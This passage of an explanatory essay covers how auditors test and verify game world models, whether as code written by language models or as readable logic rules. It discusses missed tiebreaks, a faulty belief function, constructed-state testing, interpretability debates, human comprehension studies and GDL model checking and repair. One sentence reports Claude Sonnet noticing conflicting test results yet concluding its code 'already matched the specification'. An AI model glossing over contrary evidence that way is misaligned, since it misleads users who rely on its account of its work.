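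The prompts could have been part of the problem, since they showed only the first 30 recorded moves and cut the correct results out of the error messages. Aguilar Martín corrected the error messages and ran 12 more attempts. None of the resulting programs included the tiebreak, although nine got nearly everything else right.

The incomplete rules text is probably part of the reason. In a small trial, Claude Sonnet noted the conflicting results but concluded that its draw "already matched the specification". A programmer who trusted the text might do the same. The experiment therefore tests both whether a model can infer a rule and whether it will go against its instructions.

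The follow-up found that language models can infer some omitted rules. When the sample included a collision with a hidden wall or a pendulum's hidden stop, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. When the obstacle was a region on a plane, such as a disc, language models failed to recover it in all 156 attempts. The samples often contained enough evidence to do so, since a standard method for fitting a circle found the disc's centre and radius in 12 of 20 samples. GPT-5.4 found them in none, even when told the region was a disc. These models date from early 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

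### A wrong belief that passed 8,156 checks

Random tests can also miss an error in a belief function, the part of a code world model that infers hidden information. Aguilar Martín designed a small game called Beacon to show this.

Each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1, and must survive eight steps by alternating between 0 and 1, starting with their own type. A player who makes a wrong move loses at once. If both survive, each guesses the other's type. If only one guesses correctly, that player wins; otherwise the game is a draw. One observed move reveals a player's type, so two competent players always draw.

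Aguilar Martín then wrote a belief function that is correct until the final round, where it reverses the opponent's type. Two random players both survive to that round with a probability of 1 in 65,536. None of the 2,000 random test games reached it, so the function passed all 8,156 checks. A planner using the function lost all 1,200 of its games against the true rules.

Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game between competent planners exposed the error. These planners used the true rules and always reached the final round, where four of the 8,190 checks failed. A search that explored the deepest positions first found the error after examining 17 states, without a skilled player. Beacon is unusually easy to search because every wrong move ends the game, leaving only one path. In most games the number of paths grows too quickly for such a search to finish.

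Beacon is an artificial game, and no language model wrote its faulty function. In Leduc poker, a more natural game, 8,000 random games covered every situation that competent planners reached in 200 games. Random players explore more of the game than skilled players do because the longest betting sequences come from repeated raises, which skilled players tend to avoid.

Tests of transitions miss some errors about what players can see, however many games the tests include. In another experiment, tic-tac-toe players could not see the centre square, but the rules text did not mention this. The resulting program predicted every transition correctly but gave the right view of the board only 2% of the time. Lehrach and colleagues also test what each player can see, so their method could catch this error.

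### Testing the positions that matter

A test based on skilled games requires a simulator with the true rules or access to the real game. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) uses the real game. A coding agent writes a program that models an unfamiliar puzzle game, then uses the program to plan. After each planned move, separate software compares the predicted screen with the real one and stops the plan if they differ. This tests the program in the positions the agent's plans reach. But in the tiebreak game, the mismatch would appear only at move 100, when the game was already over.

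A tester with a written specification can set up the important position directly. *GameGen-Verifier* (Jia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) does this for games that a language model has written from a description. It turns the description into short checks, each with a starting state, a few actions and an expected result. For the tiebreak, a check could place both generals on the board, give one side an extra piece, set the move counter to 99 and make one harmless move.

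Jia and colleagues compared this method with a language model that played each game and had to give a verdict on every part of the description. On 100 games, verdicts from the constructed states matched those of human experts 92.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% for verdicts from playing. Playing also took more than 16 times as long. But when the playing agent approved a feature, it was right slightly more often (96.8% compared with 91.2%), so its main weakness was failing to confirm features that worked. The experts also judged the games by playing them, so an error in a position that none of them reached would count as correct behaviour.

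A tester who constructs a state may also create a position that could never occur, as the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out. If it matters whether players can reach the position, the tester also needs a legal sequence of moves that leads there. Tests derived from the game's description will check the tiebreak only if the description mentions it. Serapio and colleagues include turn limits among the scenarios they derive from a game's rules, but a scenario derived from an incomplete text would pass a program that omits the same rule.

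Neural simulators have a similar weakness. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) warns that estimates from a simulator trained on recorded behaviour are reliable only where the tested behaviour overlaps with the recordings.

### Which of these errors could a reader catch?

Reading the code would help most with finding errors that add something to it. Beacon's faulty function contains an instruction to reverse the opponent's type in the final round. Someone who knows that types never change would have good reason to question that instruction, even though the function passed 8,156 checks.

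The follow-up found added rules in four of the pendulum programs. Each had the correct stop on one side and an invented stop on the other, where the sample contained no evidence for or against one. Three of the four also passed a fresh sample and 100 more test runs. An invented stop appears in the code as a separate condition with its own number, so a reader could ask where it came from.

The missing tiebreak is much harder to notice. The program ends the game in a draw after 100 moves, which is a reasonable rule for a board game and is what the incomplete text led the language model to write. A reader could find the error by checking the code against the complete rulebook, but not by checking it against the incomplete text, because those two agree. The same is true of the hidden centre square in tic-tac-toe. These are judgements about what the code contains, since neither of Aguilar Martín's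 studies measured how often people spot such errors.

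## What can an auditor do with readable rules that an explained network does not allow?

With readable rules, an auditor can prove that a property holds in every state of a small game, and can correct one rule and check what else changes. Neither is practical yet for a network like Othello-GPT. Readable rules are less of an advantage when the auditor only reads the model, because people often misread even short sets of rules.

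| Audit task | Readable rules | Network with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Read the model | the text is the whole model, but it may be long | the explanation covers part of the network |
| Predict its behaviour | apply the rules by hand or run them | run the network, since the explanation may be wrong |
| Locate an error | trace a wrong fact to the rule that derived it | look for the activations responsible |
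| Correct the error | edit the rule and repeat the checks | retrain or edit the network and repeat the tests |
| Prove a property for all states | possible for small games | limited mostly to small networks and narrow claims |

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched a network perfectly, people could use the explanation instead of the network. An explanation simpler than the network must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the network 90% of the time, a user can't tell when it disagrees. An auditor also has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

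Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simpler model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can approximate one that doesn't. A probe would mislead an auditor in the same way if it decoded a board that the network does not use.

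This argument is strongest against explanations meant to imitate a whole model. A probe or a rule for a single neuron supports a narrower claim, which can be correct even though most of the network remains unexplained.

Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped more because it led the team to correct the data.

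Game states are structured data of this kind, and the code world models for Connect Four and tic-tac-toe fit Rudin's claim. But someone still has to find the rules, and the searches for larger boards ran out of time. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, measured how much converting a network into rules can lower its score. They trained networks to play Atari games from lists of objects, then extracted if-then rules that chose moves by majority vote. The best Pong network scored 19.0 out of 21, and its rules scored 15.0. In Boxing, one network scored 93.0 and its rules scored 91.2. Another Pong network scored 17.0, but its rules scored −15.8, not far above random play. These rules choose moves and are not world models. They were also extracted from trained networks, whereas Rudin recommends training an interpretable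 model from the start.

*Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, a post on the AI safety forum LessWrong, doubts that this would work for very capable systems. It argues that a mild push towards interpretability during training has almost no effect, while a strong one severely weakens the system. For example, useful levels of sparsity make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. It concedes that a moderate push may work.

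### Do the symbols mean what their names suggest?

Another LessWrong post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, questions whether symbolic models are readable at all. Its example is a diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, both of which can make a pavement wet. If random strings replace "rain" and "sprinkler", the mathematics stays the same but the diagram becomes hard to understand. The names made it readable, and nothing in the model guarantees they are accurate. Someone would have to check that the variable called "rain" tracks rain, just as they would have to check that a neuron detects trees.

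A reviewer on the forum agreed with the point but thought the title too strong, because a model's size affects how interpretable it is. Five unlabelled parameters are easier to understand than 5,000, but a model with a trillion parameters and one with a quadrillion are both uninterpretable in practice.

The objection is weaker for game rules whose names come with the game. The traces contain facts such as `true_score(p1,0)`, so a tester can compare every score a rule derives with the recorded one. The objection is much stronger for predicates a learner invents and helper functions a language model writes and names. Even a familiar name can hide a mistake, as `succ` did in the published Rock Paper Scissors rules.

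### How well do people understand learned rules?

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) measured comprehension by asking people to apply logic programs to new cases. The programs described family relations, not games. In the first experiment, 78 students who had taken a course in Prolog, a logic programming language, read four short programs, each defining a relation called only `p`. For each program, the students answered seven questions, such as whether the relation held between two people, and had to suggest a meaningful name for the relation.

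| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Mean score with a correct name | Mean score with a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who recognised the relation scored higher, though being able to work through the questions may also have helped them find its name. A helper predicate for "parent" cut the definition of great-grandparent from eight rules to three. The shorter definition improved scores only in the hardest condition, and the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

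The paper itself shows how easily a reader can miss an error. One version of the grandfather program, as printed, is `p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), father(Z,Y)`, where the helper predicate `p1` means "parent". It finds the parents of a person's father. In the study's family tree, Matilda is the mother of Harry's father, so the rule makes her Harry's grandfather. It also misses Jake, whose daughter is Ted's mother. The version without the helper predicate is correct. If some students saw the faulty program, that may help explain why so few named this relation correctly.

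The second experiment tested whether people could learn something from machine-learned rules that they couldn't work out for themselves. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in invented chemistry. Of 22 students who tried to find the rule from examples, only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases, and 5.24 after they saw the rules that Metagol had learned. A separate group of 21 students, who saw the rules without trying to find them first, averaged 4.33, so practice can't explain most of the improvement.

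*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) ran a similar test with a game. The researchers disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which a player wins by controlling three territories on one island or three with the same resource. A program related to Metagol learned a winning strategy, and the researchers turned its rules into text and pictures. To win in two moves, the player should make a move that leaves them with two lines that each need only one more territory, and the opponent with no such line. The rule for a win in three moves builds on this one and has seven parts written out in full.

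Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine, and then chose moves in 15 more. One group saw explanations during training, and the other saw only the correct answers. The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, and left out those whose initial scores were unusually high or low.

| Moves needed to win | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| One | no clear difference |
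| Two | better performance than without explanations (p = 0.028) |
| Three | performance fell after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

The same group did better with one rule and worse with another. Ai and colleagues suggest that a rule helps only if people can absorb it and if applying it takes less effort than solving the problem directly. The evidence is limited, because three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect and a sample of nine students was too small to support a conclusion. In a follow-up, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), people understood more when they learned the concepts in order of increasing complexity.

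None of these experiments had people look for a mistake in a set of rules, which is an auditor's main reason for reading one, and none compared rules with an explained network. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, July 2026) reviewed 273 studies that use rules, logic or programs to explain or constrain neural networks, and found few with human subjects.

Full game descriptions are also longer than anything in these experiments. One GDL description of tic-tac-toe is 82 lines long. *Ludii* (2019), which presents a rival system for describing games, criticises GDL descriptions as verbose and hard for people to understand. An auditor therefore needs a computer to check the rules as well as a person to read them.

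### Proving that a filled cell never empties

Suppose one player fills the cells of a board, one at a time. All cells start blank. Three rules describe what a move does, where `x` means a filled cell and `b` a blank one.

| Name | Rule |
|---|---|
| Mark | `next(cell(C,x)) :- does(x,mark(C))` |
| Keep | `next(cell(C,x)) :- true(cell(C,x))` |
| Stay blank | `next(cell(C,b)) :- true(cell(C,b)), not does(x,mark(C))` |

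To prove that a filled cell never empties, we can consider any cell that is currently either filled or blank, but not both.

| Cell now | Player marks | Rules that apply | Cell next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | this cell | Mark | filled |
| Blank | another cell | Stay blank | blank |
| Filled | this cell | Mark, Keep | filled |
| Filled | another cell | Keep | filled |

In every case, the cell is again either filled or blank, but not both. All cells start that way, so these four cases cover every state the game can reach. In the two cases where the cell is already filled, it stays filled. The variable C stands for any cell, so the same proof works for three cells or for 100, even though a board with 100 cells has about 10^30 states. An auditor of Othello-GPT would have to check its neurons square by square.

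A computer can do this kind of work on real GDL descriptions. Schiffel and Thielscher proposed automated theorem proving for this in 2009. In *Model Checking GDL through MOCHA*, Ruan, van der Hoek and Wooldridge instead translated GDL for a model checker, which tests a property against every state a system can reach. Their results for tic-tac-toe include the following.

| Property | Result | Time |
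|---|---|---|
| Until the game ends, both players have a legal move | true | 0.4 s |
| A player may pass only when it is the other's turn | true | 0.3 s |
| If x has won, x remains the winner | true | 2 s |
| Every game ends | true | 4 min 49 s |
| Each player can win if the other cooperates | true | 4 min 1 s |
| One player can force a win | false | 23 s |

The last result is correct, because good play by both sides leads to a draw. The guarantee also depends on the translation from GDL, which Ruan and colleagues tested but did not prove correct.

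A learned model can pass all six checks and still be wrong. For example, a version of tic-tac-toe that counted rows and columns as wins, but not diagonals, would pass. A check can reveal a missing rule, but only if the auditor thinks to run that check.

The computation these checks need also grows quickly. Ruan and colleagues had to replace each variable with all its possible values, which turned one rule for marking a cell into nine. They also added hints by hand to keep the translation small. In the worst case, the time to check properties about strategies grows exponentially with the size of the description. Properties that cover only a fixed number of moves ahead are easier to check in theory, but the solver may still have to search a huge number of games. *Ludii* reports that even playing chess in GDL takes too much computation, so checking its rules completely this way is unrealistic.

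### Comparing learned rules with a reference

If an auditor has the game's full specification, a solver can search for a state and a move where the learned rules and the specification give different results, so the auditor doesn't need to think of individual properties to test. In a game as small as tic-tac-toe, the auditor can instead check every reachable state, as Aguilar Martín did.

Suppose a learner drops the condition `true(cell(C,b))` from the Stay blank rule. If cell 1 is filled and the player marks cell 2, the learned rules make cell 1 both filled and blank. The solver reports this case, and the auditor can see that the false fact came from the Stay blank rule. Beckmann and colleagues, by contrast, had to study and edit the taxi network's activations to find the cause of its illegal turns.

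Two sets of rules can look different and still describe the same game. In tic-tac-toe, "x moves next if o is to move now" and "x moves next if x passes now" are equivalent, because x can pass only when it is o's turn. A solver may also find that two sets of rules disagree in a state that no legal game reaches, so the auditor has to check that the state is reachable before calling the disagreement an error.

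### Correcting a rule without breaking another

He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing General Game Descriptions (extended version)*, tested automatic repair by deleting a rule from tic-tac-toe. Without it, x never gets another turn after the first. They used a solver to search for the smallest edit that would restore certain properties, with each added or removed condition counting toward the edit's size. The basic ones were that players always have a legal move, that the game ends within nine moves, and that either player can win.

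| Requirements | One of the cheapest repairs | Effect | Time to first repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | x always moves next | both players can move at once | 35 s |
| Basic, and x's turn must not be permanent | x moves next unless x marks the corner (1,1) | both can still sometimes move at once | 51 s |
| The above, and exactly one player has the turn | x moves next if x passes now | same game as the original | 122 s |

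Under the middle set of requirements, the solver also found the deleted rule, but nothing in those requirements favored it over the rule about the corner. When strict turn-taking was added, all of the smallest repairs produced the original game. The side effects were easy to describe once someone had noticed them, and each became a new requirement for the solver. With readable rules, an auditor can repeat the proofs after each edit, though the rules don't prevent side effects.

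Repair is harder than checking because the solver must search through possible edits and test each against all the games it allows. He and colleagues demonstrated their method only on tic-tac-toe and name scalability as a likely limitation.

A network has no rule to replace. Karvonen's edits to a chess network had side effects on other pawns. They also changed its activations only in particular positions and did not permanently correct the network. Retraining changes the network permanently, but it alters weights that the network uses in many other positions, so the auditor must start the tests again.

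### What can be proved about a network?

Stan and colleagues describe formal methods that verify whether a neural network's decisions obey safety rules, or use a solver to find conditions under which its prediction changes. In a simple network, each neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero. A solver can consider both cases for every neuron and look for an input that breaks a safety rule, but 100 neurons already allow up to 2^100 combinations. Faster methods calculate limits on what each layer can output, but these limits may be too loose to prove a property that is true.

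The results are typically narrower than the proof about filled cells. They might show that no input within a certain range changes a decision, while an auditor of a chess network wants to know about every legal sequence of moves. Othello-GPT has thousands of neurons, and its attention heads add calculations that are harder to split into cases. Stan and colleagues still list scalable formal reasoning with large, general-purpose models as an open problem. An auditor could instead extract an automaton from the network and prove properties of the automaton, but the proof would apply to the network only if the two matched.

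When a property must hold, Stan and colleagues recommend building it into the system. For a game with known rules, a simulator can remove illegal moves from the options before the network chooses. The combined program will never break the rules, even if the network's model of the game is wrong.
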